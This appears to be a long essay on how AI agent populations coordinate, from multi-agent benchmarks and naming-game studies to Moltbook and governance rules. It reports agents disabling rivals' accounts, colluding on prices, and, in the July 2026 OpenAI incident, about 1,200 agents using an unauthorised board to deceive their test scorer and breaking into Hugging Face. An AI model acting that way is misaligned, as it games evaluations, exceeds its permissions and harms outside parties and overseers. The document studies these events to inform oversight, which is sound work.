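The AI researcher Beren Millidge applies Coase's reasoning to anything that pursues a single goal, whether a firm, an empire or an AI system. Growth usually makes further growth easier, since more territory brings more resources, which support a larger army. Millidge argues that coordination costs eventually stop this growth, mainly because members pursue their own interests at the organisation's expense. Laws, bureaucracies and faster communication made larger states possible by reducing those costs. If developers could align AI agents far better than any state can align people, a single organisation could grow much larger still.

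Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) similarly argues that a company whose workers were all AI systems aligned with its chief executive would avoid almost all the costs of differing values, such as monitoring and office politics. *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts AI firms with populations orders of magnitude larger than those of today's biggest companies.

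In Williamson's model of control loss, halving the loss at each link made the most profitable hierarchy a thousand times larger, which supports the direction of this argument. But aligned agents still have to pass information to each other. The agents in the distributed-sort experiments had nothing to gain by cheating, yet groups of 50 never succeeded. Better alignment can therefore raise the limit on size only until some other constraint sets it.

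Markets already coordinate more people than any organisation of this kind. The largest firms employ a few million people, while trade connects billions. Millidge's thesis can still hold, because people in a market share rules rather than aims, as Hayek argued, but it limits only groups with a common purpose. A designer who wants to coordinate more agents can either try to align them better or choose an arrangement that needs less alignment.

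Millidge (2026), in *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards*, questions whether a market and a single organisation are really different. Technology lowers the costs of both, and if those costs fell far enough, closely linked firms might behave in such a correlated way that they amounted to one larger agent. Millidge compares this to a body, which keeps itself alive while its cells depend on one another for nearly everything. Millidge calls the argument speculative.

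Correlated behaviour doesn't imply a common purpose. Trading programs acted in step during the Flash Crash of 2010, and hardly anyone wanted the result. A more useful test of common purpose is whether anyone can give the group a new goal. By that test, even a very efficient market is different in kind from a large firm.

### The three arrangements compared

"Band" in the table means an unaided group.

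| | Band | Hierarchy | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 6 if everyone must agree on a hard question, about 150 people who know one another, over 1,000 AI agents for a simple choice | Thousands of AI agents, millions of people | Billions of people |
| Shared goal | Every member knows it | The top agent holds it, and the others need only their part | None needed |
| Information each member needs | What most other members know and are doing | Its own instructions and its subordinates' reports | Prices, and its own wants and costs |
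| Enforcement | Complaints, gossip and refusal to help | Checks by superiors, who can reassign or remove a member | Contracts, courts, public records and deposits |
| Typical failure | Members can't agree, or they duplicate work | Instructions change on the way down, or one role becomes a bottleneck | Harms have no price, or many traders make the same mistake |

Most large organisations combine these arrangements. A firm buys and sells on markets, runs its departments as a hierarchy and leaves small teams to sort out their own work. A designer therefore has to make the choice for each part of a job, and can do so by asking five questions in order:

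1. Can one agent do it? If so, use one agent, which has no messages to send and nobody to wait for.
2. Can agents do the parts separately? If each step depends on the one before, extra agents mostly get in the way.
3. Must all members serve one goal? If so, a few agents can agree among themselves and a larger number need a hierarchy. If not, a market can include members who want different things.
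4. Can someone check the results? A market needs results that a buyer can check on delivery. If the buyer can judge the work only by following it closely, it belongs in a team or a hierarchy.
5. Who bears the cost of errors? Agents or operators that pay for their own mistakes have a reason to take care. If other people would pay, somebody has to check the work before it can do harm.

### When a second agent helps

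*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the first two questions. The study tested 260 combinations of nine models, six sets of tasks and five arrangements. The arrangements were a single agent and four kinds of team: independent agents whose answers the software simply joined together, agents under a coordinator, peers who debated, and a hybrid with a coordinator and some direct talk between peers. Each team had the same total budget of tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) as the single agent.

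The table shows a single agent's average success rate and the relative change with a team. For example, +80.8% means the success rate rises from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (coordinator) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (peers) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% (peers) | −11% (independent) |
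| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (coordinator) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Financial analysis can be split well among agents, with one reading company filings, another reading the news and a third looking at operations. The Minecraft tasks can't be split this way. To make a stone wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and only the third agent did anything necessary. Across all the tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

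Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the evidence for it as a precise threshold is weak. They calculate it from two regression estimates, one of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other is no longer significant when the analysis accounts for similarities between results from the same set of tasks. The table also contains exceptions. Debating peers did better than a lone agent that already completed 62.9% of the office work, while no team gained much on the command-line tasks, where the lone agent completed only 34.4%. The statistical model was better at ranking arrangements, and picked the best of the five for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, compared with 20% for a random guess.

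The fixed token budget probably explains much of the teams' trouble. It averaged 4,800 tokens per task, and a lone agent took about 7 turns, or nearly 700 tokens per turn. Kim and colleagues' formula predicts that a team of ten would take 157 turns, leaving about 31 tokens for each, enough for a sentence or two. They tested no more than nine agents, so the formula is weak evidence about groups of thousands with larger budgets.

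A team of agents can look better than a single agent because it uses more tokens. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that Anthropic's multi-agent research tool beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's own test while using 3.75 times as many tokens. A fair comparison would give the single agent the same number of tokens, if it could use them. Epoch AI expects large gains only on tasks that split into parts with little shared context. It believes most economically important tasks can be split this way, but says the actual proportion is unknown.

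### Forty-five agents with a forum

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a larger team working on a task that is easy to divide. Forty-five agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security faults. Each had its own virtual machine, and all had the same instructions and could post on a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, the experimenters assigned other agents a part of the code each to search independently.

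With Claude Mythos Preview, the agents on the forum found 266 faults using 27 million tokens (about 9.9 per million), while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 3.2 per million). But the independent agents had to look in the core code, and roughly half of the forum's 266 faults were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per fault.

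The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the forum itself helped, because the agents that used it could also search wherever they liked. A third group with the same freedom but no forum would separate the two effects. The methods did complement each other. Only 12 faults turned up in both searches, so the search with the forum, though much larger, missed 9 of the 21 faults that the independent agents found.

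Unlike a missed fault, a bad change to a shared program can spoil other agents' work. In another experiment, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game in 12 hours. The prompts left some groups to organise themselves, prescribed roles in others, and made one agent chief executive in others. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but both completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by mostly keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 completed most of its changes while also working on shared files.

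Naming a chief executive isn't enough to create a working hierarchy. Cursor's system also had narrow roles, reports from workers and rules about who decided what, while Anthropic's prompt seems to have specified little beyond who gave the assignments.

When all the relevant facts fit into one agent's context, dividing them among several agents can lead to worse decisions. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates. The facts all four agents had favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that favoured the better one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

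### Conflicting goals and other people's losses

The third question matters most when agents share something that only one of them can control. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, but didn't tell any of them about the others. Each agent soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

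Adding agents or creating a market would not have solved this problem, because there was one program and nobody had decided who could choose its language. If one owner has the final say, a hierarchy can settle the choice before work begins. If the agents serve different owners, they need property rights before they can trade.

Trade also requires sellers that compete. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents all paid the same wholesale price. Agents that could communicate privately had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those that couldn't still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. A designer should therefore test whether sellers' agents undercut one another before relying on a market to keep prices down.

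The answer to the fourth question determines how much work a market can take on. Millidge points out that firms mostly buy standard products with clear boundaries, and hire employees for work that is hard to specify or check. For example, a firm can pay a contractor for a program that passes 500 agreed tests, but to "make the product better" it needs someone who knows the context, can change direction halfway and has earned some trust.

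In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. An extra request took its sender almost no effort but slowed everyone else down. At a price of one cent per request, those requests would have cost the agents $24,000.

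A price per request doesn't help with rare, expensive mistakes. If a job is worth $10 and has a 5% chance of an error that costs somebody else $300, the expected harm is $15. The job does more harm than good, but an agent that isn't liable will still take it. A check that costs $4 and catches 80% of errors reduces the expected harm to $3, leaving a net gain of $3. Either the operator has to be liable for the $300, which gives it a reason to buy the check, or the rules have to require a check.

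### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest published example of agents working on a single goal is OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether speeds in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

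OpenAI started on September 1 by running agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. It divided the agents into groups whose members could talk to one another. Staff gave different versions of each problem to different groups. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth and others tried to prove that they can break down, so no group had to decide between the two before starting work.

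Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, showed the agents the related solution and later gave them a version of the model with more training.

They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and guide the others with them. The group that found the proof had received this guidance and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

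The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. If the successful group sent all of them, that is

2,700,000 / 10,000 = 270 messages per agent

or about three an hour. The number of ordered pairs is 10,000 × 9,999, so the message density, as Silo-Bench defined it, is

2,700,000 / 99,990,000 ≈ 0.03

Even an agent that wrote to somebody new each time would have contacted fewer than 3% of the others. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or 48,000 per message. These figures suggest that they spent most of their effort on their own work and that each communicated with only a small part of the group.

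The figures are rough because other groups may have sent some of the messages, and the successful group may have started with far fewer than 10,000 agents. A message might have had one reader or thousands. But the agents can't all have read every message, since each agent would have had to read more than eight a second for 88 hours.

OpenAI's account leaves out most of what a designer would want to copy, including how the successful group divided its work, whether it had planners, how many agents contributed to the final proof, and how the staff chose which insights to pass on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, so the group of 10,000 had human help.

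The account also doesn't show that the job needed 10,000 agents. The related problem took at most 5,000 agent-hours, while 10,000 agents running for the whole 88 hours would have used 880,000. OpenAI reports no attempt with 100 or 1,000 agents on Navier–Stokes itself, and the better model and the hints may have mattered more than the number of agents. OpenAI used about 170 billion additional tokens on the other problems and reports solving only the one for fluids without viscosity.

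Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison estimates that all 300 billion tokens would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes work would have cost $6.5 million, or $650 per agent.

The five questions help explain why such a large group could succeed while communicating so little. Agents could explore different approaches separately while all working toward one goal. A computer could check the final proof, and a failed approach used up some of OpenAI's tokens but harmed nobody else. Millidge had given novel, prize-winning research as an example of work that is almost impossible to specify and check. A Millennium Prize problem is an exception because it comes with an exact statement of what counts as a solution. Few research projects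 have such a statement, so the same arrangement might work much less well for designing a drug trial.

### One job at three sizes

Suppose that the job is to find and fix security faults in software.

Suppose an owner has ten agents to look for faults in a program with ten modules. The owner can first test one agent on a module with known faults to see how many it finds. If searching a module takes an hour, one agent needs ten hours for the whole program, while ten agents need one hour plus the time to combine their lists. An owner who can wait until tomorrow should use one agent, while one in a hurry can give each agent a module and have them all share a list of findings. The ten agents don't need a manager for this, because they all work for the same owner, who can check a reported fault by reproducing it, and there are only 45 pairs of agents to coordinate. One agent should still test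 the fixes.

With 150 agents, the software might be a product with 150 modules. Searching for faults still divides well, so the agents can use a forum, as Anthropic's did. Some should search assigned modules and others wherever they like, since the two methods found mostly different faults. Fixing faults is harder because a change to one module can break another. For fixes, the owner could appoint a root planner, ten subplanners and 139 workers, which replaces 11,175 possible pairs of agents with 149 links. A bad fix would harm the product's users, so separate tests should come before each release.

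With 10,000 agents, the answer depends on who owns the software. If one company owns it all, the same hierarchy can grow by two levels, to 1,111 planners and 8,889 workers. If it belongs to hundreds of companies and volunteer projects, nobody has the authority to direct all the agents, and the owners don't share a goal. Each owner could offer a reward for any reproducible fault in its software and let the agents choose where to search.

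False reports would then cost the owners time, so each agent should pay a deposit that the owner keeps if the report is wrong. With a reward *R*, a deposit *D* and a probability *p* that a report is right, reporting pays when

*p* > *D* / (*R* + *D*)

If the reward is $200, a deposit of $20 discourages only reports with less than a 9% chance of being right, while a deposit of $100 discourages those below 33%. Each owner would still fix its own software with a small team or a hierarchy. Projects that can't afford a reward would attract few agents, however many people depend on them, unless a government or the companies that use the software paid the reward.

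## When AI agents build their own institutions

To measure how many agents can coordinate unaided, an experimenter starts them without institutions. But the agents can build their own during the run, and if they do, the measured limit no longer holds. A group that couldn't divide up a job at 50 members might manage it at 500 once it has a message board and a few members who assign work. It might also use its ability to coordinate for something its operator never asked for.

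### A shared name without a shared list

Conventions are the easiest institutions to build, because they hold without enforcement. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether language models form them in the naming game (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 2024). At each step, the software picks two agents at random from a group of 24. Each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent sees a record of only its own last five meetings. Its instructions describe a two-player game and don't mention a group.

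Agents that chose at random would match one time in ten and lose an average of 35 points per meeting (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50). Most early meetings failed. Then one letter became more common than the others, and by round 15 every agent was using it, except in groups running Llama 2, the oldest of the four models, which took longer. If a round has as many meetings as there are agents, as in the team's later work, 15 rounds is about 30 meetings per agent. Groups of 200 needed about the same number of rounds.

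In the naming game, a group can settle on a simple convention without the list of opinions that De Marzo and colleagues gave their voters. Conventions may therefore still form after an operator removes shared records.

### A bias that no single agent has

Groups settled on some of the ten letters far more often than others, although no letter was better than the rest, and the favored letters varied by model. Sometimes the reason was the model's bias toward a particular letter. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most picked A from the start, and the group settled on A.

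Groups also developed preferences that their members lacked. Flint Ashery and colleagues had Llama 3.1 agents choose between two letters, Q and M. Agents with no history picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. The share was 48.7% at the second meeting and 56.3% at the third. The preference for M came from how the model responded to an agent's history. An agent that had failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. A small preference like this grows because agents that meet M more often also match on M more often, and an agent almost always keeps a letter that has just worked.

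Larger groups turn such a tendency into a certainty. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* used the models' measured choice probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly. GPT-4o populations choosing between the words "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of runs at four increasing population sizes. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For "her" and "his", four models had nearly identical individual tendencies, but groups of two of the models settled on "her" and groups of the other two on "his", a difference that testing one agent would not have revealed.

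### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions are spontaneous, because models are trained on scientific literature that includes many studies of coordination games. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked them about it. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered correctly that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation favours whichever word an agent last matched on, which makes agreement less surprising.

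In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. The models recommended sticking to the first successful letter, but this would keep a group from agreeing, because different pairs match on different letters first. A memorised strategy also can't explain why some groups later abandon a convention that works.

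The reply is convincing about the bias and the reversals, but it can't rule out that training contributed to the agreement itself. That matters to researchers who use AI agents as stand-ins for people, but less to an operator, whose agents will have been trained on the same literature and will form conventions whether or not they are recalling it.

### One agent can overturn a convention

In another experiment, Flint Ashery and colleagues let a group settle on one letter and then added agents that always played the other. With enough of these committed agents, the whole group switched. The share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. Groups were harder to move off the letter they tended to choose anyway, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favored letter without any committed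 agents.

These results come from old models choosing between letters, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Still, given the range, an operator can't assume that a settled habit is stable. If agents have come to treat "approved" in a file name as permission to go ahead, for example, one faulty or hostile agent that uses the word differently might change what the whole group does.

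### Moltbook and the people behind it

Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. It seemed to show institutions forming on a much larger scale. Within days, agents had apparently founded a religion and written manifestos against humanity.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) traced most of this to people. The platform claimed 1.5 million agents, but about 17,000 human accounts operated them. Li used the timing of posts to find out which agents acted by themselves. The software behind most agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take an hour, scores 0.25. Li classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and treated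 scores above 1 as a sign of human influence.

Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. None of six widely reported phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments before the platform intervened.

Timing is indirect evidence of human influence. Promotional language and the owners' profiles might also be signs of it, but neither was linked to timing. After a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents by hand, agents that had posted irregularly came back first. This fits Li's interpretation, but an owner who reconnects an agent quickly hasn't necessarily been writing its posts. The percentages are therefore rough, though the evidence that people drove the most famous episodes is stronger.

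### Norms and roles on the forum

Some order did appear. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 189 of Moltbook's topic forums with at least 100 posts each. A language model judged that 68.8% of them had at least one clear, recurring pattern of posting. Agents also objected when others broke the pattern. When posts from a token-trading scheme spread into 47 forums on other subjects, agents wrote 886 posts about it outside the trading forums. Of these, 305 were complaints, some from forums the scheme had never reached.

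In a small band, complaints work because the offender has to go on living with the people who complain. On Moltbook, 65.6% of posts received no comments, and only 2.9% of pairs of agents in contact had commented on each other's posts, so an offender could easily miss an objection. Humans may also have prompted some of the complaints.

Specialised roles were also rare. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, sorted 90,704 agents by their activity and found 93.5% of them in a barely active periphery. Fewer than 10% had a specialised role, usually starting discussions. Only 20 agents stood out for voting on other agents' posts. Among 60,045 technical threads, Yee and Koh identified 164 in which at least three agents worked together for half an hour or more. On average, these threads scored worse than similar threads with a single agent, and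 about 11 met the standard for success. The comparison is limited because the groups may have taken on harder problems, and the score depended on features such as the presence of code rather than whether anything was solved.

*Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that a few accounts quickly attracted most of the attention, and suggests that models may have learned from human forums to defer to popular accounts. If so, agents can reproduce the outward form of a society without needing it. *Form Without Function* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and attributes the result more to the agents' instructions than to their ability. Moltbook's agents mostly had no shared task.

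By contrast, *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) reports simulations in which groups of agents with work to share settled into a stable division of labour without a central coordinator. They did so faster when their members had complementary skills than when all had the same skills.

### The message board of July 2026

The largest known case of agents organising themselves around a common problem took place inside OpenAI. In July 2026 the company launched tens of thousands of agents on a security benchmark, each meant to work alone on its own task. About 1,200 of them came to share an unauthorised message board.

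Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. They published their account as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The group of agents worked to deceive the system that scored its tests, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into an outside company, Hugging Face.

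It began with a single agent that had concluded its task was impossible and posted a request for help.

| Time since the first message | Agents taking part | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours | 76 | 1,953 |
| About 5 days | about 1,200 | over 70,000, including files |

The agents didn't have to contact one another in pairs, because each could post a finding once for all the others to read.

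### A coordinator nobody appointed

About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as the founder joined the board. It had a much larger computing budget left, so the founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its projects. The newcomer saw that many agents were duplicating one another's work and began to assign tasks.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was nearer 20% on the first day and fell to about 5% two days later as other coordinators became active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. Because the sample is small, the true share of agents could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

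The estimates suggest a looser organization than the "sprawling hierarchy" under a "new boss" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. Agents other than the coordinator sent about nine in ten assignments, and the coordinator had no obvious means of punishing an agent that ignored it. The coordinator resembled an informal village leader more than the root planner in Cursor's system.

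### HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP

Agents that share files and tools can easily undo one another's work. The group developed a small vocabulary to prevent this. An "owner" was the agent in charge of a task or file. Agents used "HOLD" to ask others to wait, "VETO" to block a proposal, and "STOP" to call off work in progress. By the investigators' rough classification, around 5% or 6% of the messages dealt with this kind of coordination.

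The rules sometimes worked well. One team had agreed that only the owner of a certain file could write to it. When the file disappeared and the owner didn't answer, another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier case and did the same, announcing a countdown to give the others a chance to veto. No one did, so it restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked it. In another case, an agent asked permission to contact an outsider and dropped the plan when another agent vetoed it.

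At other times the rules failed. One agent proposed a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, too short for anyone to reply. Another issued a HOLD, found its work overwritten anyway, and began changing it back. Nobody could punish a violation except by complaining, so these rules were closer to conventions than to rules enforced by penalties.

Growth created new problems, and agents invented remedies for some of them. By the second evening, the board's main listing had reached 14 megabytes, far too much to read before every reply. One agent set up a personal mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time other agents copied it. After a case of mistaken identity on 13 July, agents began signing important messages with digital keys so that others could check who sent them. By the end of that day, 19 agents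 had sent 429 signed messages. At least one recipient seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

### Risking a task for the group

Some of the group's experiments could end the run of the agent that carried them out. The coordinator often had a long-running agent recruit volunteers. These recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and they could be insistent. When one volunteer tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, another agent urged it to honour its commitment because the result would help hundreds of others.

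Several volunteers thought they had little to lose because they believed they had already spoiled their own chances. One with a large budget left hesitated, then reasoned that its own chances were near zero anyway. Others helped at some risk and with nothing to gain, for example by arranging to send back information that would arrive only after their own runs had ended.

Wijk and colleagues noticed no free riding, but in Yadav and colleagues' experiment o3 had withheld information from its group. Training may explain the difference. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but examining this was outside the investigators' remit. Whatever the cause, an operator can't rely on agents being too selfish to organise.

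### How private aims became a group goal

OpenAI had given each agent the goal of passing its own test. But the tests were alike, and the benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way. About 95% of the agents on the board also ran on the same model. Many of them therefore faced the same obstacle and were inclined to try similar ways around it. Once these hundreds of agents had a channel for talking to each other, finding one general solution that would serve them all became a group goal that nobody had assigned.

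The agents needed little instruction to join the break-in. When one agent reported a success, participation among those already on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%. The investigators had AI agents classify why 100 agents joined in the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason. Ninety-seven wanted information about how their tests were scored, while only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. No human carefully checked these labels, but the gap is wide. Most agents joined because the group's project also looked useful for their own task.

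Checking each agent's instructions would therefore not have revealed the group's goal. An operator has to consider what goal the agents would share if they could communicate, especially when something makes many of their tasks fail in the same way.

### How much the organisation helped

Together, the agents achieved several things that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even in a very long run. But by 13 July the agents hadn't found the general solution they were looking for. The investigators say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

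Their doubt is reasonable, because much of the group's effort went into defeating a check on how agents had obtained their answers, and the investigators understand that OpenAI never ran such a check. Hundreds of agents shared the false belief that it did, and organised several days of work around it. An agent that had never heard of the check might have got a passing score sooner.

The account has gaps. The investigators had around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on AI agents to read most of them. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents under investigation, and they tended to adopt the outlook of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators warn that this may have made the activity look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. OpenAI could also remove non-public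 information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

### When the runs ended

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended their runs. All eleven agents that their analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the break-in were gone by early that morning, and activity on the board fell sharply.

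The institutions outlasted their founders. The remaining agents introduced signatures a day later. After 13 July, another set of agents discovered the board and copied the practice from the messages there.

Erasing the messages wouldn't have been enough either. Agents had used an earlier board in June, and OpenAI wiped it on 6 July by switching to a fresh copy of the service that carried it. New runs began late on 7 July. The new agents could still reach one another through that service, and within 20 hours some of them were exchanging messages again.

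## Setting, enforcing and testing rules for a population of AI agents

Wiping one message board didn't stop OpenAI's agents from organising on another. An operator who wants to allow some kinds of organising and prevent others needs rules that the agents follow and a way to check whether they do.

### Seven steps

Suppose twenty companies run 500 AI agents on a shared computing cluster. The cluster's owner can write a rule against hogging processors, but the rule will have little effect on its own.

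The owner should first name who decides what the cluster is for. Törnberg wants people to keep authority over a population's purposes and the risks it may take, and to be accountable to those affected. If the agents voted on the purpose, the company that started the most copies would win. If most agents ran on one model, their votes would also reflect little more than one opinion.

Each agent needs a person or company that is responsible for it. Designers of identity systems often propose giving agents cryptographic keys for signing their actions. A key proves only that the signer holds it, so two copies with the same key look like one agent. The cluster's software should issue a new key to every running copy, link it to a company, and cancel it when the run ends. It should also record which model the agent runs on, because otherwise a company could replace the model and keep the old agent's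 good reputation.

The owner then has to state what agents may do. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) writes rules in a format devised by Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. Each rule specifies who it covers; whether it requires, permits or forbids an action; the action and its object; the condition under which it applies; and the consequence of a breach. For example, a company must not hold more than 40 processors while others are waiting, or the software will pause its newest jobs. The limit applies to the company because a limit per agent would only encourage the company to start more agents.

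Vague wording is especially risky when agents share a model, because they will tend to misread it the same way. In X's experiment with a restricted file, agents broke the restriction in 12.0% of 384 runs when nobody had told them about it and in 7.0% when they had a brief rule. They never broke it when the rule also explained that relabelling or summarising a file doesn't lift the restriction.

The owner should observe the agents through the software's own records of what they did. The owner has to combine these records by company, since ten copies of an agent could each take a tenth of a secret file, which would look harmless on its own. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may miss their mistakes, so a different model or an ordinary program is safer.

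Because a company can restart a deleted agent, the owner should sanction the company, for example by keeping its deposit or reducing its share of the cluster. Threatening the agent itself may not work because, as Perrault and Wilder point out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), it may not care about the reputation of its future continuations. Excluding an agent can still help the others. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites an experiment in which cooperation rose from 19% to 85% when agents could cut their links to defectors. But if 200 copies make the same mistake at once, the owner should pause that version of the model and have it fixed rather than count 200 separate offences.

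Companies also need a way to appeal. The agent may no longer exist when the appeal is heard, so the log has to contain enough evidence to settle the case without the agent. A second judge running on the same model would probably repeat the first judge's error, so appeals should go to a person or a different model. A refundable fee would discourage a company from filing thousands of automated appeals.

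Finally, the owner has to revise the rules. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) warns that incentives erode as participants adapt to them. People may take years to adapt, but a model update can change hundreds of agents' behavior overnight, so the owner should retest the rules whenever a company changes its model.

### The governance graph

Several of these steps can go into a single public document. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Institutional AI*, propose a governance graph, which sets out who can act, what the enforcer can observe, which actions carry a cost, and how it records and reviews evidence. The graph consists of states that an agent can be in and the permitted transitions between them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used this one for firms in a simulated market:

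| State | What it means for the firm | How the firm leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Nothing | Evidence of collusion leads to a warning |
| Warning | A public notice, but no cost | It expires, or further evidence leads to a fine |
| Fined | Loses 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit, with a minimum fine of $200 | Sustained good behaviour, or persistent collusion leads to suspension |
| Suspended | Can't produce anything for a fixed time, such as five rounds | The time runs out |
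| Credited | A short period of rehabilitation after using a credit earned by good behaviour | It returns to active |

Two programs outside the agents enforce the graph. A detector compares public market data with fixed thresholds. A controller then moves the firm to another state, using only transitions in the graph, and records the move in a log that nobody can edit. Neither program uses a language model and, apart from suspensions, neither changes what a firm decides to produce.

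The graph limits the enforcer as well as the firms. In the experiment, the controller rejected 244 requests to suspend a firm because the firm hadn't been colluding for long enough.

### Two sellers and two products

The experiment used Cournot competition, a market model in which firms choose how much to make and their total output determines the price. AI agents ran two firms, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Each firm could make up to 100 units per round, in any mix of products A and B. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they saw the quantities, prices and profits of the last 30 rounds and kept notes for themselves.

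Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues were repeating a 2024 experiment, *Strategic collusion of LLM agents*, whose figures show what the firms could gain. If the two firms together made *Q* units of a product, its price in dollars was 100 − *Q*/2. One firm could make A for $40 and B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. From these numbers, one can calculate two possible outcomes:

| | Each firm's output of its cheaper product | Each firm's output of its dearer product | Price | Profit per firm |
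|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 46.7 | 26.7 | $63.33 | $1,444 |
| Dividing the market | 60 | 0 | $70 | $1,800 |

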